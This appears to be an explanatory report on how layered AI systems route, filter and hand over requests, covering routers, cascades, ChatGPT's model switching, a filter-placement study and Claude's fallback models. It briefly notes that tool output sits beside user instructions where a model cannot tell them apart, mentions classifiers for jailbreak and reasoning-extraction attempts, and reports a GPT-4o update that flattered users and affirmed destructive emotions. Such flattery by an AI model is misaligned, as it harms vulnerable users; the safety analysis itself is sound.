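# Hidden decision points in layered AI systems

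## What a layered AI system is, and what it means to ask where a decision was made

A layered AI system is software in which several components handle a request, one after another, before the user receives a result. One is usually a large language model, a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The others screen the request, choose which of several models will handle it, add material to it, check the reply, or carry out actions such as a search or a booking.

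Researchers often call such a chain a compound AI system. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces the term to *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a 2024 post from Berkeley's AI research group by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues. They defined it as a system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, and contrasted it with a model on its own. They favoured such systems partly because they give developers more control. Training cannot guarantee that a model will avoid a given behaviour, but a developer can filter the model's output. The term is used loosely, and *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) lists "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program" as overlapping labels.

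When several components share the work, the one that delivers the result may have had no influence on its content. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) lists a version of this among the field's open problems. When such a system becomes less accurate, any upstream component may be the cause, and the figures operators usually watch, cost and response time, do not show which one.

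### The parts, in the order a request meets them

A request normally passes through an input filter first. A filter is a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Depending on the category, it can block a text, have it rewritten or pass it to another component. Gravara and colleagues explain that filters are kept separate from the model that carries out the request so that the operator can audit and update them without changing that model.

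A router then chooses which model or agent handles the request (an agent is a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools). *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) treats the router as a separate layer from the models it chooses among. Routers can choose before any model responds or after a first reply.

Software assembles the prompt for the chosen model. Along with the user's words, the prompt may contain the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, and documents that a retriever has fetched from a database or search index. The user often sees none of this. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, produces a draft from the prompt, and an output filter screens the draft before the system sends it. Some systems add a verifier, which checks the draft for quality and can make the generator try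 again.

Tools have no fixed place in the order. A tool is an outside capability such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine. The generator calls it partway through, the result goes into the prompt, and the generator continues. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, point out that a tool's output enters the model's context as text, next to the user's instructions, and that the model cannot reliably tell the two apart.

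In some products, a human reviewer finally approves, edits or rejects the software's output. Few products have all of these parts, and many have several of one kind.

### One request through four stages

Take an invented example, the help assistant of a pharmacy chain. It has four stages.

1. The input filter passes a request or blocks it. A blocked request gets a fixed notice.
2. The router gives the request a medical-risk score between 0 and 1. At 0.5 or above, the request goes to a restricted model; below that, it goes to the full model.
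3. The model that received the request writes a reply. The full model can write anything. The restricted model can only fill in one of three approved letters, A, B or C, each of which declines to answer and refers the customer to a pharmacist.
4. The output check passes the reply or replaces it with a single line: "We cannot help with this request."

A customer asks whether she may take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The filter passes the question. The router scores it at 0.62 and sends it to the restricted model, which fills in letter B. The output check passes the letter, and the customer reads a polite refusal.

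The router determined that she would be refused, although anyone looking for the component that turned her away would probably start with the restricted model, which wrote the refusal. That model can send only three letters, none of which contains an answer, so she would have been refused even if the pharmacy had put the most capable language model in the world in its place. The output check could not have helped her either, because its only alternative is a ruder refusal. If the score had come out at 0.48, the router would have sent the question to the full model. We assume that the full model would have answered and that the check would have passed the answer.

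The *output site* is the component or person that produces the result the user sees. Here it is the restricted model. A *decision point* is a stage whose verdict, if different, would have changed the outcome in that particular case. The router is the only decision point for the customer's refusal. The input filter is not one, because she would still have got a refusal if it had blocked her question instead of passing it.

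### A working definition

Below is a more careful definition of when an outcome is *settled*. It is this report's own working definition, not an established one.

Number the stages from 1 to n. After stage k has returned its verdict, list every outcome the user could still receive if the later stages returned any verdicts that the wiring allows. Call this list R(k), with R(0) for the list before any stage has acted. Each verdict can only strike outcomes off, never add them, so each list contains the next:

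R(0) ⊇ R(1) ⊇ … ⊇ R(n)

After the last stage, one outcome remains. The outcome is *settled by structure* at the first k for which R(k) has only one member. If the chain has a loop, as when a model calls a tool and then resumes, each pass counts as a new stage. The pharmacy's lists are as follows.

| After | Verdict | Refused or answered: what is still reachable | Exact text: what is still reachable |
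|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | none | refused, answered | block notice; letters A, B, C; one-line refusal; anything the full model can write |
| Input filter | pass | refused, answered | letters A, B, C; one-line refusal; anything the full model can write |
| Router | restricted model | refused | letters A, B, C; one-line refusal |
| Restricted model | letter B | refused | letter B; one-line refusal |
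| Output check | pass | refused | letter B |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) describes models of this kind, in which a tree represents every course that events could take and possibilities close as time moves up one branch. Arthur Prior, who developed these models in the 1960s, thought that anyone who hears that something was possible should ask "When was it possible?" In the ibuprofen example, an answer was possible until the router returned its decision.

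Under this definition, when every stage in a chain can refuse and no later stage can undo a refusal, any stage can settle a refusal. Only the last stage can settle an answer, because a later stage could still refuse after any earlier one. If the pharmacy had answered the customer, the output check would have settled that answer because it came last, even if it had never blocked one.

That last result sounds wrong, and it shows why structure is not enough. Suppose the pharmacy drops the three letters and replaces the restricted model with an ordinary language model instructed to decline medical questions. Stage 3 can now write an answer, so judged by structure alone, the refusal is settled one stage later than before, once that model has declined. But if the model declines 998 of every 1,000 questions the router sends it, an engineer who wants to know why customers get no answers should still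 look at the router.

An outcome is therefore *settled in practice* at a stage when later stages could still change it but, as built, would not. To judge this, we have to compare all the requests that receive the same verdict at that stage, because in a chain without randomness any single request always ends the same way, and its outcome would count as settled as soon as it arrived. If nearly all the requests with that verdict end in a refusal, whatever else differs between them, the verdict settled the outcome. Requests that pass the pharmacy's input filter end in many different ways, so passing the filter does not settle the outcome.

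The EU's highest court has reasoned in much this way. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes scores that predict whether a person will repay, and banks use them when they grant or refuse loans. The court had to decide whether the score already counted as an automated decision under EU data protection law, or whether only the bank's later act did. It treated the score itself as the decision, relying on a finding that an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The bank was the output site and was free to lend, but in practice the score had already settled the outcome.

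"Almost all" is a matter of degree, and the definition sets no limit on exceptions. Somebody has to choose that limit, and if it allows many exceptions, nearly any influential stage will count as having settled the decision.

A component can also settle an outcome without making a difference to it. Suppose the full model would have declined the ibuprofen question too. The router's verdict still left only refusals reachable, so it settled the outcome by structure. But it was not a decision point, because the opposite verdict would also have led to a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) calls the general problem pre-emption. Two assassins aim at a dictator; one fires, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The death did not depend on the first assassin's act, because the second would otherwise have fired, but the first still killed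 him. A customer who complains that the router denied her an answer is claiming that the router made a difference. Testing that claim requires finding out what the full model would have done, which cannot be determined from a list of reachable outcomes.

In published work, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş come closest to the structural half of the definition. They studied a security gateway that screens an AI agent's tool calls, and they describe a stage as a position, meaning that what it can change depends on which inputs reach it and what the surrounding rules do with its verdicts. Their gateway is fail-closed, so it blocks any case left unresolved. This rule produces more of the correct blocks credited to the last tier than that tier's classifier does.

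All of this assumes that someone can see how the components are connected. Gravara and colleagues distinguish systems whose developers specify which component handles what, and in which order, from agentic systems, where the order emerges at run time from a model's own planning. In an agentic system, many outcomes may stay reachable until the end, in which case the structural test is of little use and only the test of practice is left.

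### How finely to describe the outcome, and the system

The right-hand column of the table gives a different result from the one beside it. If the outcome is the exact text the customer read, the system's structure did not settle it until the output check passed letter B. All four stages were decision points, because a block, a different route, a different letter or a failed check would each have put different words on her screen. If the outcome is only whether the system refused or answered, the router is the only decision point. If the outcome is whether the refusal mentioned a pharmacist, it was again settled at the output check, because the one-line refusal does not mention one.

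No single description is the true one. The customer wanted an answer, so she needs the coarse description, while a lawyer examining what the letter promised needs the fine one. In practice, mistakes happen when someone switches between them, for example by showing that the model chose the wording and concluding that it chose to refuse.

How the system is divided matters in the same way. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) models a decision process as a network of sites, which hold information, and channels, which transform it. Any site or channel can be split into smaller ones, and some questions have an answer only after someone has made the split. For example, the pharmacy's router splits naturally into a scorer, which returned 0.62, and a step that compares the score with 0.5. Given that score, the comparison could have only one result, so in the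 finer description the scorer settled the refusal.

But the threshold of 0.5 affected the outcome as much as the score of 0.62. The score was computed while the customer waited, whereas somebody had picked the threshold months earlier. The working definition holds the system's design fixed, so it counts only verdicts returned at run time. The lists therefore leave out the design-time decisions they depend on, which are the threshold, the three letters, and the rule that the output check may replace a text but not send the question back to the full model.

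Gravara and colleagues built a question-answering prototype that shows how much such a number can change a system's behavior. A trained classifier sends each question either to a small local model or to a larger commercial one, and a threshold sets how confident the classifier must be to keep the question local. With the same classifier and questions, the commercial model handles most of the traffic at a threshold of 0.9, while most questions stay local at 0.3. The threshold also changes the best number of passages to retrieve, which was 5 at 0.9 and 15 at 0.3. If one engineer sets the threshold and another sets the number of passages, neither alone determines how well the system answers.

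### Four questions that sound like one

"Who decided this?" can mean at least four things, and each has a different answer in the pharmacy example. The restricted model produced the output, but the router settled what it would be. Perhaps an employee set the rule or threshold that the router applied, or perhaps it was a supplier's default of 0.5 that nobody ever changed. The pharmacy chain is presumably responsible, possibly together with the supplier. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, who develops or sells a high-risk system, and the deployer, who uses it. Brännström and colleagues argue that assessing the two separately misses questions that involve both.

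Responsibility does not follow from the other three answers. A router cannot owe anyone an explanation, but a company can, even if it doesn't know which of its components settled the case. Courts sometimes infer where the decision lies from what is owed. In the SCHUFA case, one argument was the finding about "almost all cases". The other, as Verfassungsblog reported it, was that people would lose protection, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, if the score did not count as an automated decision. The second argument is a good reason for a legal classification, but it is not evidence about which stage fixed the outcome, and the two arguments could easily have supported different conclusions.

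The same four questions arise when no software makes the decisions. Brännström and colleagues mapped how a municipality fills senior posts while it was still considering an AI recruitment tool. A recruiter and a hiring manager each score the applications on a four-grade scale, then meet to draw up a shortlist. Tests, interviews and reference checks follow, and the hiring manager makes the final selection. One of the questions the study assigns to candidates is "Was I hired, and at what step was I eliminated?" For a candidate dropped at the shortlist meeting, that meeting settled the outcome, although the final selection produced the result. The criteria came from a requirement profile that predates the process, and the hiring manager is formally accountable for the choice. Nobody formally records the reasons for the choices made at the meeting, so the candidate may learn at which step she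 was eliminated but not why.

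## Routers that choose which model answers

The pharmacy's router had one score, one threshold and two models to choose between. Commercial routers usually have more of each, but they work in the same order. They take measurements, or signals, from the request, predict how well each available model would answer and at what price, and apply a rule that picks one. (Some language models also contain "routers" that select parts of a single network, which is a different mechanism.)

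### From signals to a choice

The signals that take the least computation come from the text itself, such as its length or the rarity of its words. Moslem and Kelleher describe routers that add facts about the models, such as price, speed and specialty. Developers often train a classifier to turn these signals into predictions, using records of which models answered past questions correctly. RouteLLM, one of the routers in their survey, instead estimates how likely a strong model's answer is to beat a weak model's. Its training data came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and from another language model's judgments. RouteLLM's estimates therefore reflect which answers people or a language model preferred, and those answers may be incorrect.

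A rule then weighs quality against cost. In its usual form, the router picks the model m for which this quantity is highest:

Q(m) − λ × C(m)

Q is the predicted quality, C is the expected cost, and λ (lambda) is how much quality the operator will give up to save one unit of money. The table shows an invented example with three models and three values of λ, with costs in cents.

| Model | Q | C | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
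|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.698 | 0.69 | **0.65** |
| Medium | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.81 | **0.77** | 0.57 |
| Large | 0.90 | 2.0 | **0.86** | 0.70 | −0.10 |

Each model is chosen once, although the question and the predictions stay the same, so λ affects the outcome here as the threshold did in the pharmacy example. Prediction errors can also change which model is chosen. At λ = 0.1, a router whose prediction for the medium model is 0.08 too low gives that model a total of 0.69 and sends the question to the large one.

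*SCX Router* (Stepanov, Smechov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula. The router scales predicted performance and cheapness to between 0 and 1, then adds them with weights α and 1 − α. This ranks the models as the formula above does with λ = (1 − α)/α, except that the router scales the logarithm of the cost, so doubling the price has the same effect for a cheap model as for an expensive one.

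The system first removes every model that fails a fixed requirement on privacy, safety, the country where data may go, the tools the task needs or the length of text the model can take. It then applies the formula to the remaining models, so savings cannot bring an excluded model back.

The cost term also lets earlier choices influence later ones. Providers often charge less for conversation history that a model has already processed, while a different model has to process all of it at full price. Stepanov and colleagues point out that long conversations therefore tend to stay with the same model. A router may choose a model for the first message because it suits the task, then keep it for the twentieth mostly because switching has become expensive.

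A cascade postpones the choice until a small model has answered. A check then estimates the quality of that answer, and a larger model takes over only if the estimate is too low. The check may use the probabilities the small model assigned to its own words, or a separate verifier. If the small model in the table answers every question and the check passes 30 percent of them to the large one, the average cost, excluding the check, is 0.1 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.7 cents, compared with 2.0 cents for using the large model every time. However, users whose questions are passed on wait for both models.

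The check in a cascade is based on better evidence than a router's choice, because it uses the small model's actual reply. The check is also a decision point. If the small model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the check may accept it, and the large model never receives the question. Moslem and Kelleher note that production systems often combine routers and cascades.

A router's log normally contains only the answer from the model that ran, so anyone trying to improve the router can't see how the other models would have answered. The pharmacy's customer can't see this either. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that trains routers on such logs and corrects for the bias in which model got which questions.

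### How much happens before the generator starts

*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks the model in one of its last steps. The system has three layers, called signals, decisions and plugins.

The signal layer can run thirteen kinds of checks on a request. Four are simple checks of keywords, language, length, and the user's permissions, and take less than a millisecond. The other nine need a neural network and take 10 to 120 milliseconds. They include checks for topic, difficulty, personal data, and attempts to talk the model out of its rules. Each check returns a yes or no and a confidence score.

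The decision layer combines these results with AND, OR and NOT. A hospital might write a rule for requests that concern health and contain personal data. If several rules match, the system applies the one with the highest priority or the highest confidence. Each rule has its own list of permitted models.

The winning rule also determines which plugins run. Some run before the model and can send a fixed reply for safety reasons, reuse a stored answer, or add retrieved documents and standing instructions to the prompt. One of thirteen selection algorithms then chooses a model from the rule's list. Other plugins run on the finished answer, for example to look for invented facts.

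When a patient asks the hospital's assistant about her test results, the system determines which signals her message triggers, which rule applies, whether to send a fixed or stored reply instead of generating one, what text to add to her question, which model will answer, and which provider's server will run it. Most people would call only the choice of model "routing", but the rule can restrict that choice. If it permits only models on the hospital's own machines, the selection algorithm cannot choose a model elsewhere, even one with higher predicted quality.

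The configuration also limits what the system measures. To save time, the system computes only the signals that at least one active rule uses, so a deployment without a rule about difficulty never measures difficulty. Liu and colleagues present the flexibility of configuration as the main advantage of their design. A clinic can keep sensitive questions on its own machines, and a software company can use the same program to try the cheapest model first. That flexibility also means that someone who has read all the code still needs the configuration file to tell which model will receive a given sentence.

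### ChatGPT: routing by difficulty

The best-known router is ChatGPT's. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and 9to5Mac describes automatic routing as its defining feature. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* called the product a "single auto-switching system". GPT-5 was a group of models, some quick and cheap, others slower "thinking" models that reason at length before they answer. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had thought it was one model. The router replaced a menu of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a "very confusing mess".

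The GPT-5 router sent many more users to reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures from Altman showing that the use of reasoning models rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Most of the increase presumably came from people who had never picked a reasoning model from the old menu.

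The launch still went badly. According to Goldman, customers complained about losing their favorite models and about a lack of control, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, thought the router might be sending parts of one query to different models, which would explain contradictions in the answers, but he could not confirm it. OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users, said it had fixed faults in the routing, and let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. The Decoder reported that it also added a label showing which model had written an answer when the user hovered over the Regenerate button.

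### ChatGPT: routing by sensitivity

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that switched models in response to sensitive content. It had announced in a blog post that it would redirect messages showing "acute distress", but users found that the switch happened far more widely. The Decoder reported that they had identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" behind some replies. One user, Lex, ran tests in which harmless emotional or personal messages often went to that model, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness. A second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", seemed to receive requests that might concern something illegal. These users' findings are good evidence that harmless messages could trigger a switch, but not a reliable measure of how often they did.

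Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch from the user's chosen model to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 built to take extra care. It chose separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Turley compared this to the existing routing of hard questions to stronger models, but users rarely object to that.

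On 3 October OpenAI began routing messages that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, instead of to slower reasoning models. The change applied to users on Auto or a non-reasoning model and was meant to give them quicker replies. According to its release notes, OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts, and the model now handled such messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking.

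In *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI repeated this account and described a related plan for teenagers. A system would estimate each user's age and direct anyone under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT. If it could not estimate the age with confidence, it would treat the user as under 18. An adult whose age was unclear would therefore get the more protected version by default, much as a fail-closed gateway blocks whatever it cannot resolve.

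### How ChatGPT chooses now

OpenAI has since withdrawn most of the routing by difficulty. MacRumors reported that GPT-5.1 still had an automatic mode in November 2025. On 11 December, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and for users of Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI said that these users preferred the ordinary chat experience, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to saving money. The two explanations are compatible. The Decoder noted that the change also ended the forwarding of these users' distressed messages. OpenAI justified this by citing the better safety scores of its newer fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant.

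Paying users kept the automatic switch longer, though by June 2026 they could turn it off. In August, Help Net Security reported that a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, now gave Plus and Pro subscribers both quick and longer answers. On 14 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for both plans. OpenAI had launched this routing as GPT-5's main feature. In the same entry, it wrote that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", and it repeated this exception on a help page. Users had attacked the safety routing as patronizing. Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT decide when to think longer.

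Usage limits can also change which model answers. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini for people who had used up their allowance of the standard model, and left it out of the menu because it served only as a substitute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a similar switch for subscribers to the 200-dollar plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. Both switches depend on how many messages the user has already sent, regardless of what the new message says.

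Because a router can switch models for several reasons, it is hard to tell why any one switch happened. In a 2026 forum thread titled *Issue: Silent model downgrade / incorrect model routing*, a user wrote that a smaller GPT-5.5 model had answered a request for a GPT-5.6 thinking model. Nobody has verified the report. Even if it is accurate, the user could not have told whether the cause was a spent allowance, a safety switch or a software fault.

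OpenAI's help page lists refusals and "additional checks" for higher-risk cybersecurity requests. It does not mention transferring requests to a less capable model, though "additional checks" is vague enough to include that. Claude, by contrast, has fallback models that answer after a filter has declined a request.

### What the choice of model settles

ChatGPT's router decides almost nothing under the structural test. GPT-4o and GPT-5 can each write practically any text, so nearly every reply stays reachable whichever model receives the message, whereas the pharmacy's restricted model could send only three letters. The router's influence appears only under the test of practice.

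The router's choice most clearly affects capability. If it sends a small model a type of problem that the model cannot solve, most of those problems will go unsolved. The choice also determines the price, roughly how long the user waits, and which policy applies, since developers train models to different standards of caution. ChatGPT's users noticed style most. The Decoder reported that people attached to GPT-4o complained of the new model's "coldness", which they would have encountered in reply after reply, whatever they wrote.

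The generator still determines which facts the answer includes, their order and wording, and usually whether to help or refuse. A router that sends a message to a stricter model makes a refusal more likely, but the refusal still has to come from that model.

The router's choice also matters more when the models differ more. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it had brought the tone of Instant and Thinking closer together, so that more effort would not feel like a switch to another model. If that worked, the choice between them now affects style less than it did in 2025. When two models would give equally good answers, the choice does not affect quality.

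### How often routers choose badly

Measuring a router's mistakes requires running every candidate model on the same tasks and seeing which did best. Stepanov and colleagues, who work for the two companies behind SCX Router, did this with eight models. For each task, their classifier marks the models it predicts will be among the best. Depending on the model, between 74 and 84 percent of these marks were correct. The classifier found 95 percent of the tasks on which Gemma 4 31B was among the best, but only 65 percent of those for Qwen3 32B. A router with this pattern will tend to favor a generalist like Gemma and pass over a model that would have done just as well.

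These errors often reduce performance only a little, because the second-best model does nearly as well as the best. For the same reason, choosing between models brings little gain. On 1,000 tasks, the router scored 0.707 on average, while the best single model scored 0.696 when used for every task. The router did better on language tasks (0.726 against 0.659) and slightly worse on reasoning (0.824 against 0.834).

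Even the small overall advantage is doubtful. Stepanov and colleagues chose the 1,000 tasks from benchmarks on which the router had shown some gain, which favors the router, but they also picked the best single model with hindsight, which favors that model. They report no margins of error. They conclude that routing helps most when the models' results differ and the request contains clues to the difference.

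A safety router is also hard to get right because the messages it looks for are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages show acute distress, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will redirect 90 distressed messages and 999 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and neither Turley's statement nor OpenAI's October notes give real ones, but they show how a fairly accurate classifier could produce Lex's finding that most redirected messages were harmless.

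### The dispute over undisclosed switches

Whether those 999 switches matter depends on how much harm a wrong one does, and OpenAI and its critics disagree about that. If the only effect is a slightly more careful reply, a company should accept many wrong switches to reach 90 people in distress. The critics did not think the harm was small. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quoted one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their own tolerance for risk. Many had paid for access to a particular model and could not turn the switching off.

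The history of GPT-4o supports OpenAI's case. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model so flattering that, as The Decoder recounts, it affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. A person in a crisis is unlikely to open a menu and look for a more suitable model, so if a better one exists, the system has to make the switch. The case is weak on evidence that the other model is better. OpenAI says experts guided the work and its tests went well, but these are the company's own assessments.

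This is a reasonable argument for switching models, but not for doing so without telling users. A notice could make a distressed person feel watched at a bad moment, which may be a reason not to give one, but Turley did not make that argument. He offered disclosure on request, which helps only users who already suspect a switch. Because the system chose a model separately for each message, a subscriber who wanted to know which one she was talking to would have had to ask after every reply.

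## Filters that block, rewrite or hand over a request

ChatGPT's safety router is partly a filter, because a classifier checks each message and its result triggers the switch. Every filter has three parts: a classifier that scores a text, a threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no, and an action that follows a yes. The action may be to block the text, rewrite it or hand the request over to a fallback model.

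Developers can change the threshold and the action without modifying the classifier. Microsoft's commercial filter, Azure AI Content Safety, rates text for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm on a scale of safe, low, medium and high. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1,250 chatbot replies. The filter blocked 41.0 percent when a "low" rating was enough for a block, 9.6 percent when the threshold was "medium" and 1.8 percent when it was "high".

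### What a filter can settle from each position

A filter that reads the user's request can block it before the generator runs, in which case the user can only receive the fixed notice. Because the model never wrote a reply, nobody can check afterwards whether it would have written anything harmful. If the filter passes the request, as in the pharmacy example, the outcome is still largely undecided.

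An output filter checks the finished reply, so it doesn't have to predict from the question what the model will write. If it blocks the reply, the system discards an answer that the operator has already paid for, though the operator can compare that answer with the filter's verdict. The system must either delay the reply until the check is complete or show the text as it is generated and perhaps retract it. When the model is an agent, the check may come too late, because a filter on the final message cannot recall an email that the agent sent earlier.

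Some systems use both positions, and an answer then has to pass two checks.

### The Microsoft and Goodfire study

Hu and Park's team at Microsoft and Goodfire compared these positions directly. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts on the filter's four subjects, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one with outside filtering switched off. People then rated every prompt and reply for harm, and counted a text as harmful if they rated it "medium" or above.

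Hu and colleagues tested four configurations. Three of them block, after checking only the input, only the response, or both. The fourth checks the response and tries to rewrite it if the filter objects. Two measures describe what users finally received:

- *Usefulness* is the share of all requests that ended with a harmless, relevant reply on the screen.
- *Harmful Exposure* is the share of all requests that ended with a harmful reply on the screen.

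The researchers repeated the comparison with a different filter and replies from GPT-5, using 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection. Language models, not people, graded those results. The table gives both sets of results, with the 95 percent confidence intervals from the study's main text.

| Configuration | Usefulness, 1,250 prompts | Harmful Exposure, 1,250 prompts | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Harmful Exposure, ToxicChat |
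|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Input only | 47.84% (45.08–50.61) | 1.28% | 84.31% (83.34–85.24) | 0.28% |
| Response only | 85.68% (83.63–87.51) | 2.40% (1.69–3.41) | 92.55% (91.84–93.21) | 0.62% (0.45–0.86) |
| Input + response | 45.84% (43.09–48.61) | 0.96% | 83.20% (82.20–84.15) | 0.19% |
| Response + rewrite | 95.04% | 2.40% (1.69–3.41) | 95.99% | 0.62% (0.45–0.86) |

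Among the configurations that only block, checking the response preserved far more useful replies than checking the input, and checking both let the fewest harmful replies through. On the 1,250 prompts, moving the filter from the input to the response raised Usefulness by 37.84 percentage points (interval 34.96 to 40.80). The order was the same on ToxicChat, though the gap was much smaller.

This is because the generators, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, usually declined harmful prompts or answered them safely. Annotators rated 618 of the prompts harmful, but only 37 of those got a harmful reply. Another nine harmful replies came from harmless prompts. One of these prompts merely stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and GPT-4 responded by describing how it breaks fingers, which an input filter could hardly have predicted.

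### Why the classifier's accuracy is a poor guide

The classifier was very good at identifying harmful prompts. Based on counts calculated from the study's rates, it flagged 622 prompts, of which 581 were harmful, and missed only 37 harmful ones. But only 30 of the 622 blocks prevented a harmful reply, because the generator would have handled the other 592 requests safely. Anyone who judged the classifier on its own would therefore probably have put it in the wrong place in the system.

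The same filter performed badly on replies. It flagged 120, of which only 16 were harmful, and missed the other 30 harmful replies. A team that chose where to filter based on accuracy would therefore have filtered prompts and lost nearly half of its useful replies.

Compared with checking only the response, the input filter kept 14 more harmful replies from users but also blocked 473 more useful ones, or about 34 for each harmful reply prevented. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the harmful replies contain. Hu and colleagues suggest that a team first set the highest Harmful Exposure it will accept and then choose the most useful configuration below that limit. With a limit of 2 percent on these prompts, the team would have to filter the input despite losing those useful replies.

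Nearly half of the 1,250 prompts were harmful by design, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. As a rough check, the researchers replayed 150,454 real requests from two days of use through two of the configurations. Dropping the input filter and keeping the response filter lowered the share of blocked requests from 0.1489 to 0.1143 percent, or about 52 fewer blocks. The share of harmful replies among those shown rose from 0.0785 to 0.0798 percent, or about two more replies. Privacy rules kept people from reading this material, so an automatic grader assigned the harm labels, and nobody validated them.

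The result also depends on the generator often refusing harmful requests. If it complied more often, many more harmful replies would reach the output filter, which missed two thirds of them in this study. Hu and colleagues caution that the order may change with other models and languages, longer conversations, and agents. They used the same filter in every position, and it was built mainly for short, prompt-like texts. A filter designed for long replies might do better on outputs.

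### Rewriting a reply instead of blocking it

In the fourth configuration, a flagged reply goes to a second stage. Small classifiers called probes read the internal activity of a compact language model, Qwen3-4B, and use it to choose between a rewrite and a refusal. Qwen3-4B then writes the new text, and the original filter checks it once. If the filter flags the new text too, the user gets the fixed notice. Choosing and writing took 0.47 seconds on average with probes, compared with 13.8 seconds when a large language model made the choice.

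Blocks fell from 9.60 to 0.24 percent, and Usefulness rose above its level without any filter. Harmful Exposure did not change, because the filter had never flagged the 30 harmful replies that reached users, so they never went to the rewriter.

The study counts refusals as useful, provided that they refer to what the user asked. The probes sent 83 of the 120 flagged replies to be replaced by a refusal and the other 37 to be rewritten. Three of the new texts failed the second check, so at least 80 of the 117 that users would have seen were refusals. One prompt claimed that Hindus are less successful because they are unintelligent. The generator rebutted this at length, and annotators rated the rebuttal safe. The filter flagged it anyway, and the rewriter replaced it with a short notice about a policy on harmful stereotypes, which the study's measure counted as no loss to the user.

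Real rewrites can also lose content. One turned a reply that recommended specific dating apps into general advice about online communities. In some cases close to the topic of self-harm, the reviewers found the rewriter had removed crisis-line details from the original answer. They could not estimate how often this happens.

### How Claude hands a request to another model

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, uses the third kind of action, handing over a request. Its Fable 5 model is open to the public, while Mythos 5 is restricted to vetted partners. According to the system card, a safety and testing report that Anthropic published for the pair in June 2026, both models have the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Its new classifiers screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by extracting its reasoning, and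 work on building frontier AI models.

When a classifier declines a request, the category it reports determines what happens next. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the rules for a newer model, Opus 5.5. Flagged requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8, those about virology or toxicology go to Opus 5, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked. Opus 5 has different rules and hands over hacking requests but not biology questions, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the kind of long research that could lead to serious harm.

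A filter can be triggered even when the user has typed nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, material from connected services and its memory of earlier chats. A student who asks for a summary of a web page could be switched from Fable 5 to another model because of a paragraph she has not read.

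In Claude's own apps, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the reply with the name of the model that answered. This is much more open than the unannounced switching that angered ChatGPT's subscribers. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface, or API, receive a refusal unless they turn the fallback on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the system reads the category, runs the same request on the model recommended for that category, and returns one reply with a record of the handover.

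A classifier can also decline a request after part of the answer has appeared on the screen. The second model then continues from that text, so a single reply may contain text from both models. If the second model is overloaded, the system doesn't try it and returns the refusal. Two developers could therefore send the same request and get the same decision from the classifier, but one could receive an answer and the other a refusal, depending on whether the second model was overloaded.

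One filter decision can also determine which model answers later messages. In the apps, the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. In the API, later requests that allow a fallback normally go straight to the second model for about an hour. A harmless tenth message may therefore go to Opus because of something in the third.

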